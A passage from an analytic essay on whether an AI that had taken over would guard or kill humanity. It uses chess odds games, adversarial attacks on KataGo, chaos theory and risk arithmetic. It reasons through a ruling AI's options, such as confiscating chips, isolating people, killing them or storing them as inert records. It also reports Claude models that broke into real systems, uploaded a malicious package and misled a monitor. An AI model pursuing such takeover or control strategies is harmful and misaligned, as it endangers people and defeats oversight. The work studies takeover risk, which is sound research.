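Neither conclusion is reliable for very large gaps, because the formula comes from games between players whose ratings aren't too far apart. Elo first used a slightly different curve, based on the normal distribution, which fits such games about equally well. At 400 points it gives the weaker player 8% instead of 9%. At 1,200 points it gives about 1 in 90,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and at 3,600 points less than one in a billion billion billion. Nobody could play enough games across gaps that large to find out which curve is more accurate.

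In some games, a player can have no chance of winning. A child who has learned the right replies at noughts and crosses never loses, however clever the opponent. The Elo formula never gives a chance of exactly zero, but that is a property of its curve, so we can't conclude from it that a superintelligence would always be beatable.

Scores also count draws, so an expected score of 1% could mean that the weaker player wins one game in a hundred, or draws two and wins none. The difference would matter a great deal to an AI trying to keep its position. The rules also limit both sides, by giving them equal forces and preventing the stronger player from, for example, locking the other out of the room.

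### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by having the stronger player start without some pieces, which they call giving odds. These games can be used to weigh skill against resources, because the pieces given up to level the scores measure how much material the stronger player's extra skill is worth.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program, and volunteers have adapted it to play at odds. These are some of its results against strong human players:

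| Date | Opponent | Leela played without | Opponent's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Navara won 6, lost 2, drew 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Liang won 1, lost 6, drew 7 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Benjamin won the match |
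| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | a few minutes | Leela won 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, lost 5, drew 8 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | its queen, while Xiong gave up a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |

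The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura was the world number two when he lost 14–2. Xiong is one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that he was the only person to come out ahead in that challenge, although several other grandmasters tried.

The handicaps are large. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values a missing knight at about three pawns at the start of a game, a rook at four and a queen at eight. It estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even with an extra rook, and 2,600 with an extra knight. Players' accuracy was scored by comparing their moves with a top program's. Nobody in the Jerusalem tournament beat Leela from a rook up without scoring at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the positions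 complicated, and most people eventually overlooked something.

Skill at ordinary chess doesn't fully explain these results. Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won comfortably and Liang lost badly nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to a new network trained specifically for odds games. A program without such training can do much worse. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes starting a queen ahead of Stockfish, another superhuman program, and winning easily. An AI that was generally far more capable than people might similarly need specific practice at overcoming a disadvantage.

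Thinking time mattered about as much as pieces. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2,900 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, but only about 2,300 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Part of this gap may come from the different opponents. In Jerusalem, Leela moved at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once, while its opponents could think for over an hour. A more recent example comes from Go, in which players surround territory on a grid with black and white stones. In July 2026, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, by two games to one. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the last by 11.5 points.

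Shin had considerable help. He started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He did best by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. Years of preparation could similarly help people living under an AI, but only if the AI were prevented from using those years to think.

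These matches are more relevant to a takeover than to its aftermath. An AI that is still trying to take over may have far fewer resources than humanity, like Leela playing without a rook. Once it has won, it has the advantage in both skill and resources. The equivalent match would have the human start without a rook, and nobody organises those because the result is obvious in advance.

The side with more material also benefits from even trades. At the start of titotal's game, the extra queen gave 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. Trading off all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, with fewer pieces left to set traps. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela odds programs, applies the same reasoning to the side with less material in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He says it is better to be behind by 9 to 8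 than by 5 to 4, so Leela avoids even trades. An AI that had taken over would want to simplify too, for example by confiscating chips and laboratories, because each tool it took would leave people with fewer ways to surprise it.

A player who is too weak to win may still be able to draw. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, an amateur with an online rating of about 2,080 reports drawing five and losing nine of 14 fast games against Leela, which played without a rook. In some of the draws, he locked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. By the Elo formula, his score of 2.5 out of 14 implies that he was only about 265 points weaker than Leela at those odds, although he won none of the games. An opponent like this would pose little threat to an AI, though it might be hard to defeat.

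### The attack on KataGo

So far, the stronger side's advantage looks dependable. The main evidence against this comes from Go, where researchers have found a strategy that beats superhuman programs, even though almost anyone can beat a player using it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. The attacking program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could get KataGo's network's evaluation of any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

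The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo moved without looking ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, at a setting that made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

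The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, including Tony Wang, one of the researchers, who calls himself a weak amateur. Yet its 97.3% score against KataGo would, by the Elo formula, make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo. It also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, without having trained against it. Wang points out that a person with that record against the world's top-rated human would rank among the top 250 players. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. That assumption fails here because the attacker usually beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would beat.

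People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since beaten several more top programs the same way.

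KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to study Go, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness before they did. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an account of the later research, suggests that the ring weakness lasted so long because such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it had too little training on them. Each new attacker probably finds one or two of many such flaws and then stops looking.

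A player can therefore be very strong on average and still have a rare fatal weakness. Average strength is how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets, while worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. An explanation of Leela's odds play on the chess site Lichess uses rock-paper-scissors to show how the two can conflict. Paper is the best choice against someone who always throws rock, but a player who always throws paper is easy to beat with scissors. Security measures designed around how people usually behave might likewise be cheap and effective most of the time but fail against someone who behaves very differently.

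### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded in late 2022 by adding ring positions to a small share of its training games. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training of the attack produced a version that worked again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was the developers' extra training, which had continued. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to stop it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

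New attackers beat all three. The table shows how often the attackers won and how much the defending program searched before each move. A few thousand search steps are enough for KataGo to outplay any human.

| Defending program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, extra training | 4,096 | 47% |
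| KataGo in December 2023, more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*. The rows involve different attackers, so they don't measure steady progress or decline, but they show that a defence that works perfectly against one attack can fail against a later one. One attacker used a new trick, unrelated to rings, that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, though at a much lower search setting of 512 steps.

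The defender can improve its odds by looking further ahead, although increasing KataGo's search by a factor of about 2,400 only cut the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 steps but 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that any particular attack, once known, took little computation to stop. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, but nobody had managed it.

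### Would people get the same chances?

The researchers had advantages that an AI could deny to people. They had a copy of KataGo that never changed, could test it as often as they liked, and faced no penalty for losing. Developing the ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computation on a single advanced chip. People under a ruling AI would have no copy of it to practise on, and they might not get a second attempt if the first failed.

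Direct access isn't always essential, though. Pelrine beat programs he had never been able to inspect, and the ring attack works on programs from several developers. But he learned the attack from a program that had access to KataGo, so access was necessary at the start. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could develop a method on a public system and then use it against a private one. People might be able to practice against an old AI model on a forgotten hard drive, if the ruling AI had descended from it or learned in a similar way. A thorough redesign might have removed the AI's old flaws, but the new Go program also had a redesigned network and was still vulnerable to rings.

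People sometimes find a winning idea with almost no practice. In 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, an earlier program, and his one win followed a move that AlphaGo hadn't predicted (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). His win is much weaker evidence than the attack on KataGo, because a player about 240 Elo points behind should expect to win one game in five even if the stronger player has no special flaw.

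A ruling AI could also learn from each attempt to resist it. In these experiments, KataGo did not learn during play, so it could lose the same way a hundred times in a row. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. An AI with most of the world's computers could also train attackers against itself, and it might easily have the extra computing power needed to find new attacks. But it would still have to think of the right kind of attack to look for, and it could learn only from attempts it survived.

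The best reason to discount the Go results is probably that KataGo can only play Go. It can't learn to avoid the ring trick from an explanation, as a human novice can. A superintelligence could presumably recognise that it was in an unfamiliar situation and think it through, so it should rarely make a mistake that an amateur would spot. It could still have flaws that neither it nor people had noticed, and a hidden rival AI might be better than people at finding them.

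The possibility of a fatal flaw in the AI changes how p, the chance that people seriously harm its position, depends on the capability gap. Suppose people have a one-in-a-billion chance of winning an ordinary contest, as at a gap of 3,600 Elo points, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and exploiting a fatal flaw. Then p is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the flaw. Another 1,200 points of ability would cut the chance in an ordinary contest a thousandfold but leave p almost unchanged, unless the extra ability also made fatal flaws rarer or harder to exploit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the AI can't infer that p is tiny from a huge gap in average strength unless it is also confident about its worst-case performance.

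### How the world differs from a game

A Go player can only place a stone or pass. People resisting an AI would have far more options, so there are more situations in which the AI could have a flaw. The AI would also have more options. KataGo can't take away an opponent's stones before the game or forbid a suspicious opening, but an AI that had taken over could confiscate equipment, separate people who might work together, and decide what they were allowed to learn.

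In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Outside games, people could hide a plan, but the AI could hide much more, including whether an apparent weakness was a trap. Pelrine could study complete records of successful attacks, while people resisting an AI might not learn why an earlier attempt had failed.

Chess organisers disqualify players who get help from a computer, and the Leela challenge refused its prize to anyone suspected of it. People resisting an AI wouldn't be bound by such a rule. The researchers who attacked KataGo couldn't have outplayed it themselves, so they used a fraction of the computation behind KataGo to build a narrow program that could make it fail. A rival AI built to exploit one weakness might similarly need much less hardware than one that had to match the first AI at everything. People would still need enough hardware to build it and a way to find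 the weakness.

KataGo can also lose a game and start another without losing anything it needs. A ruling AI could survive any number of draws but might lose everything in one defeat, so even a very good average result might not be enough. It could also get rid of its opponents to avoid a rare defeat, whereas KataGo has to play any opponent it is given.

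## Why unpredictable action leaves some risk, and how large it could be

No AI, however capable, could foresee everything that billions of people were about to do, partly because of physical limits, partly because people keep some things to themselves, and partly because there are so many of them. But the AI can often stop an act without foreseeing it, so unpredictable people are not necessarily dangerous.

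### What no mind can predict

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they ruin any detailed forecast. In AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position five times as accurately would extend the forecast by only one bounce. Extending it to 24 bounces would take measurements about 240 million times finer than an atom.

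Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some predictions have a limit on their accuracy that no amount of intelligence can overcome, because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable. For example, we can estimate how often pinballs end up in the drain by counting, even though nobody can work out where a ball will be after 20 bounces.

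Estimates of such a ceiling can easily be too low. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful weather simulation at about 10 days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, reproduced the weather of 2020 with some skill for 33 days. They found the best starting conditions for each forecast by working backwards from the weather that followed, and it is not known whether forecasters could find such conditions in advance. A superintelligence might therefore predict further ahead than today's forecasters expect, though not indefinitely.

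The evidence on whether human brains are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews studies of everything from single neurons to whole societies and finds that both chaotic and orderly behavior seem possible at every scale. The retina, for example, responds in a regular pattern to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically to one that flashes more than 15 times. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), even the most accurate possible copy of a chaotic brain would stop matching the original within about a second.

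Unpredictable thinking gives resistance limited protection, because an AI could still predict some actions and notice others. It might have no idea what a chemist will say next and still be sure that she will go to work on Monday. Building a rival AI takes chips, electricity and probably years, and having hard-to-predict thoughts behind the project doesn't make it harder to notice.

Chaos could do more to protect people from manipulation. Heninger and Johnson suggest that an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people whose reactions it couldn't predict. Steering a chaotic system takes constant small corrections, each made before the last error has grown too large. One forum commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that people are very easy to manipulate, and that many humans already do it well. Another replies that if a weak superintelligence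 had to keep correcting its influence on someone, a nature retreat might clear that person's mind. The first commenter seems closer to the truth, since advertisers and cult leaders manipulate people successfully without predicting their exact thoughts. But cults also lose members, and an AI that relied on persuasion alone would probably lose its influence over some people too.

### Secrets, dice and very large numbers

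People also know things that the AI may not, such as where someone buried a hard drive or which neighbour can keep a secret. Unlike the uncertainty caused by chaos, this uncertainty shrinks as the AI's surveillance improves. With a microphone in every room, the AI would learn most of what people told each other, though not what they never said.

Even under close surveillance, people could deliberately make themselves unpredictable. Another participant in the same discussion points out that an agent can base its decisions on high-quality randomness. If conspirators roll a die to choose among six hiding places, a perfect psychologist who knows all six has only a one in six chance of guessing the right one.

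Large numbers make people easier to predict on average. An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will. The risk to a ruling AI, however, would come from exceptions. If one person in a billion has the right combination of talent, luck and stubbornness to cause serious trouble, there are about eight such people in a population of 8.2 billion. People might also cause trouble by working together, and a population that size contains about 34 billion billion possible pairs, before counting larger groups.

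### Predicting an act and limiting its effect

A chess program doesn't need to predict its opponent's move, because it can respond after the move is played. Similarly, a prison guard doesn't need to predict which wall a prisoner will try if all of them are too high to climb.

A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* helps explain why unpredictability alone is worth so little. Suppose an observer watches Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and before each move estimates the probability of everything it might play. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer finds the two programs' moves equally hard to predict. But an unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. People who chose their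 plans by rolling dice would be in RandomBlue's position unless all the plans were good.

One critic, commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, notes that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes as well as by forecasting it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because humans live in the same chaotic world and still make plans. It adds that outside control can make some chaotic systems predictable. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration holds it upright.

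AI Impacts accepts much of this. A good pinball player can keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, and engineers can sometimes design the chaos out of a system. It also thinks people helped by specialised AI programs would be unlikely to compete effectively with a superintelligence. It claims that chaos makes the advantage of greater intelligence smaller than one might expect, but the advantage could still be enormous.

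A ruling AI can limit people most effectively when every dangerous plan depends on something it controls. If nobody can build a rival without thousands of advanced chips, an AI that controls all such chips doesn't need to know who wants to build one, or why. Limits also work better when dangerous plans are slow. An AI that notices a hidden data centre a year before it is finished has plenty of time to respond, even if it didn't predict the project.

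The AI also needs enough different responses. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby expressed this idea in a formula, which *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses available to whoever is trying to keep control, K is the variety that passive defences absorb, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcome. All four are logarithms, so subtracting them is equivalent to dividing the underlying numbers. If people can cause 1,000 kinds of trouble, the AI has 50 responses, and its passive defences cut the kinds of trouble by a factor of four, at least five outcomes remain possible (1,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 4).

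Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls this a limited tautology and warns that treating it as a general law may lead designers to overlook good options. A single locked door can defeat a thousand different plans, but the formula makes it look as if the AI needs a separate response to each one. The formula can account for the door only by counting it as a large K. For an AI guarding people, barriers that work against every plan are therefore worth more than a long list of clever responses.

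### When limiting fails

Some acts do their damage before the AI can respond. Unlike chess players, people resisting an AI wouldn't have to take turns with it. If someone released a program that could take over the AI's machines in seconds, an AI that noticed it a minute later would be too late to stop it.

A barrier can also have a gap that nobody has recognized. The guard with four high walls doesn't need to know which one the prisoner will try to climb, but the prisoner could still escape in the laundry van that leaves every Tuesday. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes how an agent can surprise a more capable one by searching a part of a complicated domain that the other handles badly. The successful attacks on KataGo are a real example.

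Finally, some dangerous things are hard to separate from harmless ones. The AI could stop people from misusing computers by taking away every computer, but then hospitals would have none. If it leaves some in use, it has to distinguish medical work from a disguised attempt to train a model, so it again depends on prediction.

People would surprise the AI every day, almost always harmlessly. A surprising action would be dangerous only if the AI had left a route open for it and could not respond before the damage was done. The chance of that may be extremely small for any one action, but the AI would face a great many surprising actions.

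### How small the chance would have to be

Suppose the AI wants the total chance that people ever ruin it to stay below one in a billion, and plans to leave 8.2 billion people free for a million years. That comes to 8.2 × 10^15 person-years. If every person-year adds its own separate risk, the average chance per person per year must be below

10^−9 / (8.2 × 10^15) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−25

The AI couldn't establish such a small probability by watching people. Statisticians use a rough rule that if something hasn't happened in N independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/N. After a century without a disaster, the AI would have observed 820 billion person-years, so it could conclude that the chance per person-year was probably below about 1 in 270 billion. That limit is still about 30 trillion times too high. To establish the smaller probability, the AI would need an argument for why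 people couldn't succeed.

The calculation overstates the risk because people's chances of success aren't independent. Thousands of people might be able to exploit a gap in the AI's control of chips, but only if the gap exists. If the chance that it exists is one in a million, the total risk from it can't exceed one in a million, however many people look for it.

It also matters a great deal whether the danger fades. Suppose people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the AI every year. Over 100,000 years, disaster is almost certain. But if the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and then halves each year, the total is at most

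r + r/2 + r/4 + r/8 + … = 2r

where r is the first year's risk. That makes the total 2 in 10,000, however long people stay free, and 99.9% of it falls in the first ten years. Something like this could happen as people's chips wore out, their experts died and the AI strengthened its defences.

Halving every year may be optimistic. If the risk halved only once a century, the total would be about 145 times the first year's risk. Part of the risk might also never go away, such as the risk from a flaw in the AI's software that it never found. Even if this part were one in a trillion per year, it would add up to one in a million over a million years.

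The chance of losing everything would stop growing once the AI had spread beyond human reach. If it had already sent machines towards other stars at close to the highest achievable speed, nothing that people launched later could catch them. (A radio signal could overtake the machines, so the AI would have to make sure that they ignored false orders from home.)

The table shows the highest average chance per person per year that keeps the total below one in a billion, assuming a constant population of 8.2 billion and separate risks.

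| How the risk lasts | Highest chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Constant for a million years | 1.2 × 10^−25 |
| Constant for 1,000 years | 1.2 × 10^−22 |
| Constant for 30 years, until the AI is out of reach | 4.1 × 10^−21 |
| Halves every year | 6.1 × 10^−20 in the first year |

If the risk fades over time or the AI escapes Earth quickly, the target becomes tens or hundreds of thousands of times easier to meet. Even then, every number in the table is far too small for the AI to confirm by experience in the time available.

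### The chance that the AI is wrong

An AI that relies on an argument for its safety has to consider that the argument might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this problem for human risk assessments, such as those for particle accelerators. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they have really worked out its chance if their argument is sound. With X for the disaster, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one, the full probability is

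P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a ruling AI calculates that people have a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining it. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and if it does, people's real chance is 1%. The total is then about

10^−9 + (10^−2 × 10^−4) ≈ 10^−6

or one in a million. The possibility of error contributes about a thousand times as much as the calculated risk, so reducing the calculated risk to zero would make almost no difference. To bring the total down to about one in a billion, the AI would have to reduce the chance of a serious error to below one in ten million.

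People don't get close to that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer slips of this kind, and it could check much of its mathematics with formal proofs. But Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model or the underlying theory, and a proof can't show that a model includes everything that matters. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million tons, because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Similarly,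 a valid proof that people can't build a rival with the chips they have wouldn't rule out a rival if the AI had undercounted those chips.

A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. An American particle accelerator ran for five years before Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence, without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets can consider the question. When they corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The probability of disaster given an error therefore matters as much as the probability of the error, and is usually harder to estimate.

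Several independent arguments would reduce the risk. If the AI had three, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, all three would fail together only once in a trillion cases. But it would be hard to make them truly independent, because the same mind, or copies of it, would have produced them all. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of a blind spot that undermines all three, and people again have a 1% chance of success in that case, the total risk is at least one in a hundred million.

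Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't make every action look dangerous. Nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A ruling AI deciding whether to let people live is a different case, because people could harm it in a known way, by building a rival. Killing them could also go wrong in ways the AI hadn't foreseen, so it would need to allow for error in its estimates for both options. Whether a risk of one in a million is worth removing is a separate question.

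### AI models that misread their surroundings

Current AI systems can badly misjudge their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The instructions for each test described it as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

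In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly explained away signs that all this was real. Anthropic later showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the test, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

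This may not have been an honest mistake. When the researchers replayed part of the test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged much more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route for uploading the package only when they added an unambiguous statement that the system was live. Anthropic says its analyses give some reason to doubt that the model's stated belief was entirely genuine. In a later test, the model's reasoning also misled one of the company's newer monitoring systems, which shows that a check can repeat the error it is supposed to catch.

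The incidents are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because these models were far less capable and their instructions had misled them from the start. The problem also seems to be shrinking. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, although Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world. An AI that had taken over would also have strong reasons to fix such a bias and much better tools for finding it. But the incidents show that an AI capable of interpreting evidence correctly can still fail to use it, so greater ability alone may not prevent this kind of error.

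Such a bias wouldn't necessarily make the AI more hostile to people, because how it treats them depends on the risk it believes they pose, which may differ from the real risk. The Claude models discounted evidence that would have given them a reason to stop. A ruling AI that similarly discounted evidence of danger from people would be more vulnerable to them, but it would also have less reason to kill them.

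## Weighing the cost of guarding people against the remaining risk

Guarding everyone on Earth would take a lot of power by today's standards, but only a tiny fraction of what an AI would have if it could use the Sun's entire output. The AI would also have to weigh the risk that remains once the guards are in place, and AIs with different goals could treat the same small risk very differently.

### What the guards would cost

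Soares thinks guarding people would be harder than killing them. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

One commenter replies that the AI could easily provide several superintelligent police for each person. Running them would take little energy compared with what people's bodies use, which is itself far below a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also run people's housing and local machinery. They would be copies of the AIs and robots already used everywhere else, so the AI wouldn't have to invent anything new.

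The arithmetic supports this. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts. If the guards for each person used the same amount, guarding 8.2 billion people would take 820 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at about 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 gigawatts, so the guards would need about 15 times as much. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and as a share of that the guards would use

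8.2 × 10^11 / (3.8 × 10^26) ≈ 2 × 10^−15

This is also about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

It is less obvious that 100 watts would run several guards. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* notes that the human brain needs just 20 watts, so an AI that matched the brain's efficiency could run five human-sized minds per person. A superintelligent guard might need more power, although a superintelligence might also build hardware more efficient than the brain. Today's hardware is far less efficient, and one advanced chip per person, with its share of the server, would take around ten terawatts, roughly three times as much electricity as the world now generates. But that is only about 3 × 10^−14 of the Sun's output, so the commenter could be badly wrong about efficiency and still be right that guarding people would take a tiny share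 of the available energy.

Population growth would matter more in the long run. If the number of people grew by 1% a year, their guards would need the entire energy output of the Sun in about 3,400 years. By then people would need just as much energy for food, so the AI would have to limit their numbers whether or not it considered them a threat.

The power estimate leaves out the materials for robots and sensors, which the AI would have to build once and then keep repairing. More importantly, the commenter describes the guards as impregnable, which assumes no remaining risk. Soares could accept every figure and still say that some risk remains, and that killing people would take even less effort than guarding them.

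### Christiano's estimate

In the same discussion, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity.

Christiano doesn't explain how he got these numbers, and whether they are plausible depends on the civilisation's resources. He estimates that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for one guard. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 47 kilowatts for every person alive, enough to run more than 2,000 guards per person if the guards were as efficient as the human brain. The estimate therefore makes sense only for an AI whose economy has grown far beyond ours, and Christiano is less reassuring about weaker AIs.

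Suppose we treat both numbers as upper limits and measure everything as a share of the AI's resources. The spending, C, is then 10^−12, and the chance of harm, p, is 10^−9. If "serious inconvenience" meant losing everything, the loss, L, would be 1, and the security cost would be

S = C + p × L = 10^−12 + 10^−9 × 1 ≈ 10^−9

If people could take everything the AI had, the expected loss would be a thousand times the spending on guarding them. If they could take only a thousandth of it, the two would be equal, and if they could take only a millionth, the spending would be a thousand times the expected loss.

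Christiano's wording suggests he means something much milder than ruin. But a rival AI could do far worse than inconvenience its predecessor, and if that is the danger, the few resources needed for guards are a very poor guide to the total needed for security.

An AI that faced ruin and spent only a trillionth on guards would be spending too little. Another trillionth would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of ruin by more than a thousandth of its present value. For example, suppose that doubling the spending always halves the chance. Then p × C stays at 10^−21, and

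S = C + 10^−21 / C

This total is smallest when C is the square root of 10^−21, or about 3.2 × 10^−11, which is 32 times Christiano's limit. The chance of ruin falls to the same number, and the total comes to about 6.3 × 10^−11, a sixteenth of what it was. The AI would do much better by spending more, but it would still have a security cost. Extra guards would stop helping if the remaining risk came from something they couldn't fix, such as a software flaw they all shared.

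### Living people, uploads and inert records

Guarding people only makes sense if the AI also keeps them alive. Greenblatt estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping them alive would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, or about a trillionth if it keeps them only as uploads (minds running on computers).

Nearly all of the burden of protecting people would be delay. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets off later reaches fewer of them. In the comments, Greenblatt suggests that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then carry on. He thinks leaving the Earth intact and building in space would delay the AI longer, but probably still by less than a year. After that, keeping people alive would take almost no resources. Even giving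 them a star of their own would use far less than 10^−20 of all the galactic resources.

Greenblatt also says there that sheltering living people and scanning them for upload seem to involve comparable delays, because the AI would have to round people up either way. If he is right, scanning people wouldn't save an AI much on upkeep, but it could still save on security, especially if the AI never ran the scans.

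The table combines Greenblatt's rough upkeep figures with Christiano's rough security figures for free people, again as shares of the AI's resources.

| What the AI keeps | Upkeep | Guards | Expected loss, if people could ruin the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, living people | under 10^−9 | under 10^−12 | under 10^−9 |
| Running uploads | about 10^−12 | probably less | probably less |
| Inert records | 10^−12 or less | none | none |

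On these figures, the AI would lose at most about two billionths of its resources by keeping people free, about half to upkeep and half to the risk of resistance. Keeping inert records instead would save nearly all of both. If the delays are comparable after all, records would save little on upkeep, and their main advantage would be security.

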